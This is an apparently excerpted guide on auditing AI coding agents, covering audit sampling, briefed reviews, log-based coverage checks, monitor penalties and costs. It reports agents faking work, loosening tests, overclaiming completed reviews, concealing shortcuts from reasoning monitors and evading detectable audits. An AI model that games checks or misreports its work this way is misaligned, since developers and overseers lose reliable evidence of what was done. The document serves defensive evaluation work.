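The detection rate *d* also needs measuring. Olken faced a similar problem, because some sand and gravel disappears even during honest construction. To measure this loss, Olken built four short test roads where nobody stole anything and had engineers measure them in the same way. A coding team can estimate *d* by giving its auditor several milestones known to be sound and several with planted fakes, without saying which is which. Ten planted fakes give only a rough estimate of *d*, since if the auditor finds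 nine, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Random audits depend on the agent not knowing in advance which milestones will be checked. Zhu and colleagues simulated a system that audited 20% of tasks and let a dishonest agent see which ones. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of tasks, but the violation rate estimated from the audits was zero, with an upper limit of 6.1%. Auditing more tasks doesn't solve this, because the agent behaves well in whichever tasks it expects the auditor to check.

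Another test gave GPT-4.1 mini, a much older model, tasks in which a planted message told it to leak information unless it saw an audit notice. It attempted the violation 22.1% of the time without the notice and 14.6% with it. In a live run of 4,000 tasks, the upper limit on the violation rate computed from the audited tasks was 19.0%, below the true rate of 20.5%. The effect was not reliable when the planted message didn't mention the notice, so the experiment shows how an audit notice can distort the estimate more than how often agents exploit one unprompted.

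A builder can find out that a milestone has been drawn for audit even without being notified. In a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, audits changed none of the agent's results but slowed some responses, and an agent could detect the delay from timestamps. An audit drawn after the milestone is handed in can't affect what the builder saw while working on it.

### Choosing where to look

A uniform draw gives every milestone the same chance of an audit, while a risk-weighted draw gives a higher chance to those that seem more likely to be faked or would do more harm if faked. Suppose two of the ten milestones each have a 60% chance of being faked and the other eight each have a 22.5% chance, which still makes three fakes on average. The table compares three ways to use one audit, assuming it has a 90% chance of detecting a fake in the milestone it examines.

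| Draw | Chance for each risky milestone | Chance for each other milestone | Chance of catching a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Weighted, with a minimum | 30% | 5% | 41% |
| Risky milestones only | 50% | 0% | 54% |

Auditing only the risky milestones catches the most faked work, as long as the risk estimates are right and the builder doesn't react. A builder that learns the rule can fake the other eight milestones with no risk of an audit. The 5% minimum rate means any milestone could be audited, but it is below the 11% needed to deter the builder in the earlier example.

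The minimum selection probability also makes the estimated number of fakes more reliable. To correct for unequal chances, the reviewer counts each fake found as 1 divided by its milestone's probability of selection. A fake found at a 5% rate counts as 20, and one found at 30% counts as about 3.3. The estimate leaves out milestones with no chance of selection, and very small chances make it erratic.

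Audit rates may not need to change in response to the overall pattern of builders' reports. In the model by Das and colleagues, rates can differ between kinds of report, but adjusting them after seeing the overall pattern has no advantage under the model's assumptions, one of which is that each person is too small to affect that pattern. A single agent that builds all ten milestones violates this assumption, so the result applies better to a platform with many builders than to one project.

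Another option is to have a model read every milestone and flag suspicious ones for a deep audit. Suppose 10 of 100 milestones are fakes, and the model flags 80% of the fakes and 20% of the sound milestones. It would then flag 26 milestones, 8 of them fakes. If an audit detects 90% of the fakes it examines, a reviewer who audits ten flagged milestones at random would catch about 2.8 fakes, compared with 0.9 if the ten were drawn from all 100. If the model flagged only 5% of the sound milestones and still 80% of the fakes, the reviewer would catch about 5.8.

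Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) reach a similar conclusion about regulators in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. When human review is scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection, and partial investment in AI monitoring can congest the review process instead of deterring violations. A team that uses AI flags should still audit some unflagged milestones, because that is the only way to find out what the model misses.

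### After a failed audit

As with a disputed test, someone should first compare the finding with the specification and let the builder respond. If the finding is an ordinary bug, fixing it and adding a test is enough.

A confirmed fake changes what the reviewer should believe about the other milestones. Suppose four in five builders fake 2% of their milestones and one in five fakes 40%. Before any audit, the reviewer should expect an unknown builder to have faked 9.6% of milestones. One clean audit lowers that estimate to about 7%, but one confirmed fake raises it to 34%. At that rate, the reviewer should stop sampling. The reviewer should first search for the same trick elsewhere, which takes little effort, and then examine every milestone from the same builder, starting with those that later work depends on.

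The routine check also needs repair, because the fake passed it. If the audit found a permission checker that nothing calls, the routine check at every later milestone should include an end-to-end request from an unauthorised user. Before releasing SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues similarly had agents search for ways to cheat on the tasks, and closed 12 concrete exploits that the agents found. If penalties don't deter a deployed agent, such repairs may be the main lasting benefit of an audit.

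A contractor who fails an audit can lose a payment or the next contract. For an AI agent, *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) lists requesting more evidence, confining the agent to a sandbox, retraining it and revoking its permissions. In its model of repeated audits, the agent gains from a violation immediately but is restricted only after a block of tasks, so a long delay weakens the threat. Reprimanding an agent in a session it won't remember achieves nothing. The team can instead give the milestone to a different model and audit every milestone from the old one until a long run of clean results justifies returning to random audits.

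## Reviewers briefed to look for deferred work

Most milestones never get a deep audit. Their routine check often includes a quick reading by a person or a second agent, who decides whether the work looks good. In a briefed review, the reviewer instead looks for a list of markers, which are visible signs of unfinished work. The reviewer gets the specification, the frozen delivery, the builder's report and the log of the builder's actions. For each marker, the reviewer must list where it occurs, describe a search that didn't find it, or say that they couldn't check.

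| Marker | Example in the document service | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | `def delete(doc): return "success"` | Deletion belongs to a later milestone |
| TODO note | `# TODO: revoke old download links` | The note concerns a later milestone |
| Hard-coded return | `return user != "Bob"` | The specification fixes the answers, as with country codes |
| Swallowed error | `except StorageError: pass` | The code removes a temporary file that may already be gone |
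| Skipped or loosened test | `assert status in (200, 403)` | The old test required something the specification doesn't |
| Mock of the thing tested | `can_read = Mock(return_value=False)` | The mock replaces a different component, such as a payment provider |
| Dead module | Only its own tests call `can_read` | Customers will call the function from their own programs |
| Claim with no matching action | "All tests pass", with no test run after the last edit | The tests ran somewhere the log doesn't cover |

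A marker is only a reason to look closer, and the specification still decides whether the work is acceptable. Some markers are also hard to recognise. A swallowed error can sit inside code that works most of the time:

```python
def delete(doc):
    try:
        storage.remove(doc)
    except StorageError:
        pass
    return "success"
```

This function passes a demonstration whenever the storage system is healthy. When the removal fails, the document stays in place, but Alice still gets the message "success".

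The original test required a 403, the web's code for a refusal, when Bob asked for Alice's document. The loosened test also accepts a 200, the code for success, so it passes whether the service refuses Bob or gives him the file. It looks like an ordinary test, so the reviewer has to compare it with the earlier version to see the change.

A test that mocks its own subject can look just as ordinary:

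```python
can_read = Mock(return_value=False)
assert can_read("Carol", alices_document) is False
```

The real `can_read` never runs here. To find a dead module, the reviewer can search the code for its name. If only the definition and its tests turn up, probably nothing uses the module. A text search can miss uses in programs that build module names while running, so the reviewer should confirm the finding by emptying the module, as Ma and colleagues did.

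Software researchers call a comment in which a developer admits to a shortcut "self-admitted technical debt". Technical debt is the later work that a quick solution creates. A search for words like TODO, FIXME and HACK easily turns up many of these comments. But it finds only what the developer chose to write down, and most of the markers in the table involve no admission.

A feature that nobody started leaves no marker either, so the briefing needs a second part that begins with the specification. For each requirement, the reviewer names the code that implements it and traces how a user's request reaches that code. The refusal that works only for Bob fails the first step because no code refuses strangers in general. The permission checker that nothing calls fails the second because no request reaches it. Perspective-based reading, a method for human inspections, divides this work by giving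 each reader a role, such as tester, user or maintainer. At a checkpoint, one reviewer might trace what happens when a stranger asks for a document while another plans how to add the next feature.

### Comparing the report with the log

A false claim in the report takes more effort to find than a stub, because the reviewer has to compare the report with the log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports, sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents, against the record of the work up to that point. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more. The developers worked on public projects and had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

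Severe cases are rarer. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports serious misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In some of those sessions, the agent claimed that a review agent had approved the work when it hadn't.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims by type of error, using cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. The agent had overstated what the work achieved in 69% of the claims, misreported an observation in 13%, given a faulty technical explanation in 12% and credited evidence to the wrong thing in 8%. As with TODO comments, cases with admissions are easy to find, but they leave out problems that nobody noticed.

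These false claims often accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a branch that the user's pull request didn't track. Another reported that a fix was deployed and healthy, but the healthy status was for the previous version. A third tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, which took 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

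In each of these cases, a reviewer who searched the log for a push, a health check or a test would have found one. The reviewer also has to ask which branch, version or conditions the evidence applies to. Yang and colleagues recommend that reports include this information. For the plugin, the report could have stated that startup worked with a mock client and that nobody had yet tried it with the real application.

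Mistaken reports also take time to sort out after somebody notices them. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, this took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6).

### Does a briefing help?

The same researchers compared a detailed briefing with a plain question. Their FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into separate claims and compare each with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had found. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same reports and logs but asked it only to find any unfaithful claims. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

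| Reviewer | Unfaithful claims caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 |
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 |

FaithDetector raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at telling sound claims from unsound ones. A reviewer that was merely more suspicious would catch more false claims but also raise more false alarms. In one of the remaining false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a report that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded.

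The list of error types may not explain all of the improvement. FaithDetector also had to check the report claim by claim and cite evidence, while the baseline could stop after finding a few problems. Yang and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't separate these effects. A briefed review combines the list with claim-by-claim checking, so the result is encouraging for the procedure as a whole. A team that pastes a list of markers into a prompt without requiring an answer on each may gain much less.

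A smaller comparison in *The Verification Horizon* gave mixed results. The Qwen Team had a model judge whether the tests for a coding task matched its instructions. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the judge's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 75.0 to 78.7. Adding the correct solution as well raised it to 81.2. On the easier question of whether the instructions were clear, the same additions lowered the score from 93.8 to 92.3 and then to 90.8. The percentages for the harder question fit a test set with 47 positive cases, so each gain amounts to only a few decisions.

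In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models as reviewers without giving them a list of shortcuts. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, of which 249 are sound and the rest contain shortcuts from 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions and three engineers checked them. GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested in January 2026, scored 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it compared several. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for sound sessions and for sessions with shortcuts, so 63% is not the share of shortcuts that GPT-5.2 caught.

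Comparison therefore helped even without a list. Models also did better when most of the records in a group were sound. A team can apply this by giving the reviewer several earlier milestones that passed a deep audit and asking how the new one differs.

The shortcuts that models missed suggest where a marker list is likely to fall short. Models were fairly good at identifying tampered tests but poor at identifying shortcuts that depend on the purpose of the work, such as misuse of leaked information. They also tended to dismiss hollow implementations as ordinary bad engineering. Deshpande and colleagues suspected that the models had too vague an idea of what to look for, so they repeated the analysis with a more directed prompt, but the pattern stayed the same. A reviewer can have a good definition and still fail to recognize code that fits it.

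The evidence favours a briefing requiring reviewers to give an answer and a reference for every item. There is much weaker evidence that the list alone makes reviewers better, and none of these comparisons used whole milestones with known deferred work.

### Reviewers that skip the reading

An AI reviewer also reports on its own work, and that report may be false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often this happens (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for each task fit within the models' context windows. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to cheat.

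The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tool output included at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews would have misled the user. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

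Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each task.

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files out without mentioning it | 42.0% |
| Left files out but claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 76.8% |

Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of reviews that touched every file. The false claim needn't have caused the misses, since skipping files explains both. Reviewers who admitted skipping files missed even more defects, so an admission isn't a sign of a good review, but readers can learn from it that part of the work still needs checking.

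Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files and spread the evidence across them, because smaller collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in a review of a few short files, but reviewing a long milestone is more like the benchmark.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, instructing them to delegate parts of the review to subagents increased the share of runs that touched every file. But 83% to 100% of each model's remaining incomplete reviews did not disclose that they were incomplete.

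### Checking coverage from the reviewer's log

A script can measure what the reviewer read without relying on the reviewer's own account. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and only 1.8% otherwise. If a reviewer has seen the evidence for a share *c* of the defects, the expected share it reports is

0.832*c* + 0.018(1 − *c*).

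At *c* = 0.5, that is 42.5%. At *c* = 0.9, it is about 75%. The exact numbers apply only to that benchmark, but at any checkpoint a reviewer is unlikely to find a fault in code it hasn't seen. A coverage check can work as follows:

1. Before the review, a script lists every line in scope, including the changed files, their tests and the code that calls them.
2. After the review, the script extracts from the log the lines that the reviewer's tools returned, including those that any subagents read.
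3. The script subtracts the second list from the first and sends the reviewer back to the unread lines.
4. For every marker that the reviewer reported as absent, the script looks for a matching search or reading in the log.

The script should count the lines read, because a reviewer can touch a file and read very little of it. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, the agent had read fewer than half the lines. A command that names a file doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, since the command may fail or return only the beginning. Some faults can be found only by reading several files. A reviewer who reads the permission checker but not the code that answers requests can't discover that the two are unconnected.

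The reviewer's log needs the same protection from editing as the builder's. A code review tool can record which files a human reviewer opened, but this is weaker evidence because the reviewer may not have read them.

A reviewer who treats coverage as a target could print every file to the screen without paying attention to any of them, and the script would not detect it. Even in OverclaimBench, where agents had no coverage target, they failed to report about one in six of the defects whose evidence they had read. Planting a few markers in a copy of the delivery tests the reviewer's attention, just as planted fakes test an auditor's. If the reviewer misses several markers, a different reviewer should repeat the review, even if coverage was complete.

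### When markers carry a penalty

The markers help the reviewer find unfinished work. A team can also use them to change how the builder behaves, by penalising it whenever a marker appears. The Qwen Team tried this in training with a monitor that checked the log for shortcuts. It first identified seven behaviours in one model's attempts at coding tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
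| Fitting the work to visible tests | 30.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% |
| Writing the change with the grader in mind | 8.8% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.7% |

The team first made some of these harder by removing later changes from the projects' histories and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it. This couldn't stop every attempt to look up an answer, so the monitor examined the commands, network connections, opened files and final code from each attempt at a task. It compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, which described the evidence to look for, the risk and the response for each one. A match reduced the reward the model received in training.

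The team also updated the list as the model changed. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent examined new attempts, prioritizing those that had passed the tests or set off the monitor, and the team added any new tricks that recurred. The table gives average results on three versions of the SWE-bench coding benchmark.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
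| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight percentage points, while passes without a flagged shortcut rose by 20. A team that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The monitor that imposed the penalties also decided which solutions counted as hacked, so any shortcut it couldn't recognise would count as clean in these figures. The training also relied on cleaned histories, network limits and a filter for badly specified tasks, so the monitor may not account for all of the improvement. The result comes from training, so it doesn't show that giving a deployed agent the same list would have a similar effect.

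The builder may learn to remove the marker instead of doing the work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

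Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as reporting that features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the same training run. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for admissions would have seen an improvement while the problem was getting worse.

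This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the most likely reason it stopped mentioning them here.

Builders can also learn to reassure the reviewer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), 5% of shortcuts came with an explanation after the code in training without a judge, compared with 29% in training with one. The judge tended to be less accurate on shortcuts with such explanations. A reviewer should therefore inspect the code before reading the builder's explanation.

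Reviewers would be much worse off without the admissions. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more cheating than watching its actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model this way. Adding such a monitor to the training reward improved behaviour when optimisation was light, so penalties don't always backfire.

An ordinary checkpoint can cause the same problem on a small scale. If the reviewer sends back a milestone with the message "remove the TODO on line 40", the quickest response is to delete the comment. A stub that returns "success" without deleting any data can likewise become 20 lines of plausible code that still don't delete any. The reviewer should instead send a counterexample, as they would after a failed held-out test, and check the same behaviour when the work comes back.

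### Accepting declared gaps

As with audits, it is better to penalise only the gaps that the builder conceals. A declared gap carries no extra penalty, but the requirement still counts as unmet, so either the milestone goes back for more work or the team moves the requirement to a later milestone.

Suppose finishing the missing work takes *w* hours, the reviewer finds an undeclared gap with probability *d*, and concealment costs the builder an additional *L* hours. Declaring the gap costs *w*. Concealing it costs *d*(*w* + *L*) on average. Declaring is therefore cheaper when

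*L* > *w*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

If the reviewer finds 87% of undeclared gaps, the penalty *L* needs to be only about 15% of the work avoided, *w*. If it finds 60%, *L* needs to be about two-thirds of *w*. FaithDetector caught 87% of false claims and the plain question caught 60%, so the example suggests how much a better reviewer might reduce the penalty needed. If the reviewer also imposes *L* on declared gaps, declaring a gap carries a total burden of *w* + *L*, and concealing it carries a lower expected burden whenever detection is less than certain.

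The incentive works only if a declaration is specific. It should name the requirement, the current behaviour and the affected code. "Some edge cases may need more work" could cover almost anything, so the reviewer has nothing to decide on. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages omission. They suggest comparing three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. A good scoring system should give all three the same credit for the work but rate the accurate report highest.

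Reviewers sometimes mishandle honest disclosures. Some models in TRACE excused a shortcut because the agent had been open about it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, includes the opposite error. Its author first confirmed a charge of overclaiming against Claude Code, then withdrew it on a later reading because the agent's message began by saying that two functions were not implemented. The briefing should therefore have reviewers check separately whether the required function works and whether the builder disclosed any gap.

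Rewarding honesty may not be enough to make agents declare their gaps. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. They might have done worse without such training. But reading every file was tedious rather than impossible, and a model that has learned to admit it can't do something may not have learned to admit that it skipped work it could have done. A reviewer should therefore check the log and the code just as carefully when the builder declares no gaps.

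## What each check costs for what it catches

Every check takes money or people's time, and none finds every fake. A useful way to compare checks is the cost per catch, which is what a team spends on a check for each faked milestone that the check exposes:

(*c* + (1 − *f*) · *a* · *h*) / (*f* · *t*).

*c* is the cost of running the check once, *f* is the share of milestones that the builder has faked (including deferred work presented as done), and *t* is the detection rate, the chance that the check exposes a fake. The false-alarm rate *a* is the chance that it rejects honest work, and *h* is the cost of clearing one false alarm. The top of the fraction is the average spending per milestone, and the bottom is the average number of fakes caught per milestone. The formula leaves out the cost of the missing work because the team has to pay for it no matter when the fake is discovered.

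### A $5 check and a $600 audit

Suppose a company accepts 1,000 milestones and the builders have faked 100 of them. A quick AI review costs $5, detects 60% of fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of honest work. Clearing each false alarm takes an engineer an hour, which costs $100. A deep audit costs $600, detects 90% of fakes and raises no false alarms. All these numbers are assumptions.

| Plan | Milestones checked | Total cost | Fakes caught | Cost per catch |
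|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review alone | 1,000 | $9,500 | 60 | About $158 |
| Audit alone | 1,000 | $600,000 | 90 | About $6,700 |
| Audit after the quick review | 940 | $564,000 | 36 more | About $15,700 |

Nearly half the cost of the quick review comes from clearing its 45 false alarms. In the last row, the audit finds 90% of the 40 remaining fakes, assuming the two checks miss fakes independently.

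A team that already runs the quick review should use the last figure to decide about audits. If it audited everything, 54 of the audit's 90 catches would duplicate the quick review's, at $158 each. A low cost per catch isn't enough on its own, though, because the quick review misses 40 fakes.

A second $5 review with the same error rates would catch 24 more fakes at about $383 each, if its misses are independent of the first review's. If it misses nearly all the same fakes and catches only two more, each costs $4,600.

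A catch is worth paying for when the fake would do more damage than the catch costs. At $15,700 per catch, auditing isn't worthwhile for a search filter that would cost $2,000 to repair after release, but it is for a permission checker that nothing calls, if the resulting leak would cost $200,000. Auditing a random tenth of the milestones reduces the bill and the number of catches by the same proportion, so the cost per catch stays the same. Choosing risky milestones lowers it, to about $2,200 in a group where 30% are fakes. The formula also leaves out deterrence, which can justify audits that catch little.

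The result depends heavily on *f*, which varies between models. At the bypass rates that Desai and colleagues measured, the quick review would cost $56 per catch for GPT-5.5 (26%) and about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.5%). If a team switches to a model with a lower bypass rate, its checks will cost more per catch, even though they work as well as before.

Measured error rates for AI judges are similar to the ones assumed here. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives results for four models that judged 1,577 coding attempts. The last column applies the other assumptions from the example.

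| Judge | Shortcuts detected | False alarms | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% | $106 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | $121 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% | $178 |

DeepSeek has the highest cost per catch, but it catches 17 more of every 100 fakes than Qwen. Each extra catch costs about $405 in additional false alarms. If Kimi weren't available, DeepSeek would be a better choice than Qwen for a team that expects a missed fake to cost more than $405.

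### Three detectors on the same puzzles

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, AI judges and a detector for edited test files on the same work. The researchers gave 154 hard programming puzzles to three agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The researchers held out a random 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They then read the solutions that a detector had flagged.

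Clear cheating was rare on the 145 puzzles with sound tests. Codex hard-coded answers on one puzzle, Claude Code did so on three, and Gemini CLI edited the test script on one. The tests for the other nine puzzles rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. In total, the three agents cheated 14 times across 462 solutions.

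The held-out tests flagged seven of the 14 cheats. Three others had already failed the visible tests, so a checkpoint would have rejected them anyway. The last four passed every test, although the one that involved editing the test script had correct code. The held-out tests also flagged three partial solutions, such as programs that print 0 for every large input, and four honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Flagging the honest attempts is an error if the aim is to detect cheating, but a checkpoint would be right to reject them because the programs didn't meet the requirement.

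The AI judges saw the problem and the final solution, but not the tests. On the puzzles with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every cheat by Codex and Claude Code and wrongly flagged one solution. On the nine puzzles with faulty tests, it missed two cheats and wrongly flagged two solutions, though it is debatable what counts as cheating when the tests are wrong. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to the judge. When a solution to a sound puzzle failed only held-out tests and GPT-5 judged it legitimate, human review always confirmed that verdict.

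The detector for edited files raised six alarms, all on Gemini CLI. In five cases the agent had deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it had removed a time limit from the test script. All six solutions passed the original tests, so this detector caught no faked work, though the removal of a time limit should still be investigated.

The judge caught all four known cheats on sound puzzles, but four is a small sample. A judge that misses half of all cheats would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also checked only some of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so they could have overlooked a cheat that fooled all three methods.

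### Why large systems give a different result

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found gaps of up to 100 points between visible and held-out pass rates on systems of more than 25,000 lines. EvilGenie found that held-out tests add little, but the two studies mostly encountered different failures, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

A solution in EvilGenie is one short file, so a list of expected answers is easy to see. Most failures in SpecBench, like the SQL database's, involved no cheat that a reader could point to. A judge would have to trace information through thousands of lines of code to find such a fault by reading.

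The held-out tests also differed. EvilGenie drew them at random from the same pool as the visible tests, while SpecBench deliberately used tests that combined features the visible tests checked separately. Ten features form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225, so single-feature tests cover a smaller share of a system's behaviour as it grows. Zhao and colleagues similarly say the gaps are larger because connections between parts multiply faster than the visible tests do.

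AI judges also seem to get worse on longer work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 responses from several collections of reward hacking. The two best models with complete results were about 93% accurate, with false-alarm rates of 2.2% and 3.5%. On two collections of long sessions in which agents used tools, the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and their detection rates for hacks were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These collections also differed from the rest in the kinds of hacking and how researchers labelled it, so length may explain only part of the drop. But the study excluded anything over 32,000 tokens, which the record of a whole milestone can easily exceed.

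In the $5 example, a fall in detection from 60% to 35% would raise the cost per catch from $158 to about $271. Gabor and colleagues also expected judges to do worse on larger codebases. They note that METR measured a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complicated tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5 in EvilGenie. In both studies, about one cheat in six went undetected.

An AI judge may therefore be enough for a short function. For a large milestone, a team needs held-out tests to check whether the parts work together, and can use a judge to look for the cause when they don't.

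### What people and machines have charged so far

Human review is scarce. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had visible human participation.

Careful human judgement is also slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to compare deliverables for one task, which would cost more than $100 at a rate of $100 an hour. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

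AI review costs less. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review by several agents averages $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. After Anthropic introduced it, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the false-alarm rate for a whole milestone could be higher because one review can have several findings. Large changes averaged 7.5 findings, so if each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 7% of those reviews would contain a wrong one. Anthropic gives no figure for the bugs these reviews miss, so the cost per catch is unknown.

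A separate reviewer also seems to be better value than sending the builder back to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an independent AI critic raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13% to 25% more, including repairs. Rejecting the builder's first attempt to finish and telling it to continue gained 2.1 to 6.0 points and cost 60% to 76% more. The study measured correct work rather than detected fakes, so a critic that improves an honest builder's work might still miss a dishonest builder's shortcuts.

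Two benchmarks give an idea of how long acceptance tests take to write. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes building 100 test cases with automatic checkers in four to five days, including one or two days of human review. With eight-hour days, the review took about 5 to 10 minutes per case. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), agents took about 4.5 to 16 hours to build sets of 40 to 65 checked tasks, or roughly 5 to 18 minutes per task. The tasks in the first benchmark have answers that a program can check exactly, so tests for a document service may take longer.

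Reviewing tests takes far more work when they must accept every correct solution. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions, and the project discarded 68.3% overall. Even after this screening, later work found that the tests for 26 of the 500 selected tasks accepted wrong solutions.

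Agents can write such checkers, but not yet reliably enough to work unsupervised. In the *Veritas* experiments, one model, GLM-5.2, wrote checkers using eight different agent programs. On a customer-service benchmark, agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Terminal-Bench, the best result was 0.47. The checkers that worked erred mostly by rejecting correct work, which means a high *a* in the formula.

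Tests also need upkeep. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a revision of Terminal-Bench that changed 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of them, the test didn't match the instruction. The maintainers usually relaxed the test to accept any correct solution, because rewriting the instruction to match the test would have given away part of the answer. People who maintain a checkpoint have a similar choice, but if the customer needs the stricter behaviour, they have to change the specification.

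Mutation testing can be very cheap in model fees. Otterson's second experiment cost $15.34 for 20 starting test suites, each continued by two different critics. The more expensive critic cost about 56 cents per suite. That excludes the computing time for running the mutants, and the modules were small. Faulty equipment can account for most of the cost. In the first experiment, the valid runs cost $4.23, but failed and repeated runs brought the total to $11.05.

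### The six techniques side by side

The table lists these costs and the results for each technique. M marks entries based on measurements, and J marks estimates or inferences. The measurements come from different tasks and models, so they don't support a strict ranking. A "module" is a single program file. Set-up costs are for one milestone or service.

| Technique | Set-up cost | Cost per checkpoint | Human time | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Typical false alarm |
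|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 67,000–126,000 tokens for a small service (M) | Under $1 of computing (J) | 5–10 minutes to review each test (M) | Lookup tables, parts that don't work together (M) | Shortcuts that work in nearly every case (M) | A test requires something the specification leaves open (M) |
| Mutation testing | 1–2 hours to choose files and settings (J) | About 10–60 cents per module in model fees (M), plus computing (J) | 1 hour for 30 survivors (J) | Tests that check nothing (M) | Unwritten features, wrong code with matching tests (J) | An equivalent mutant (M) |
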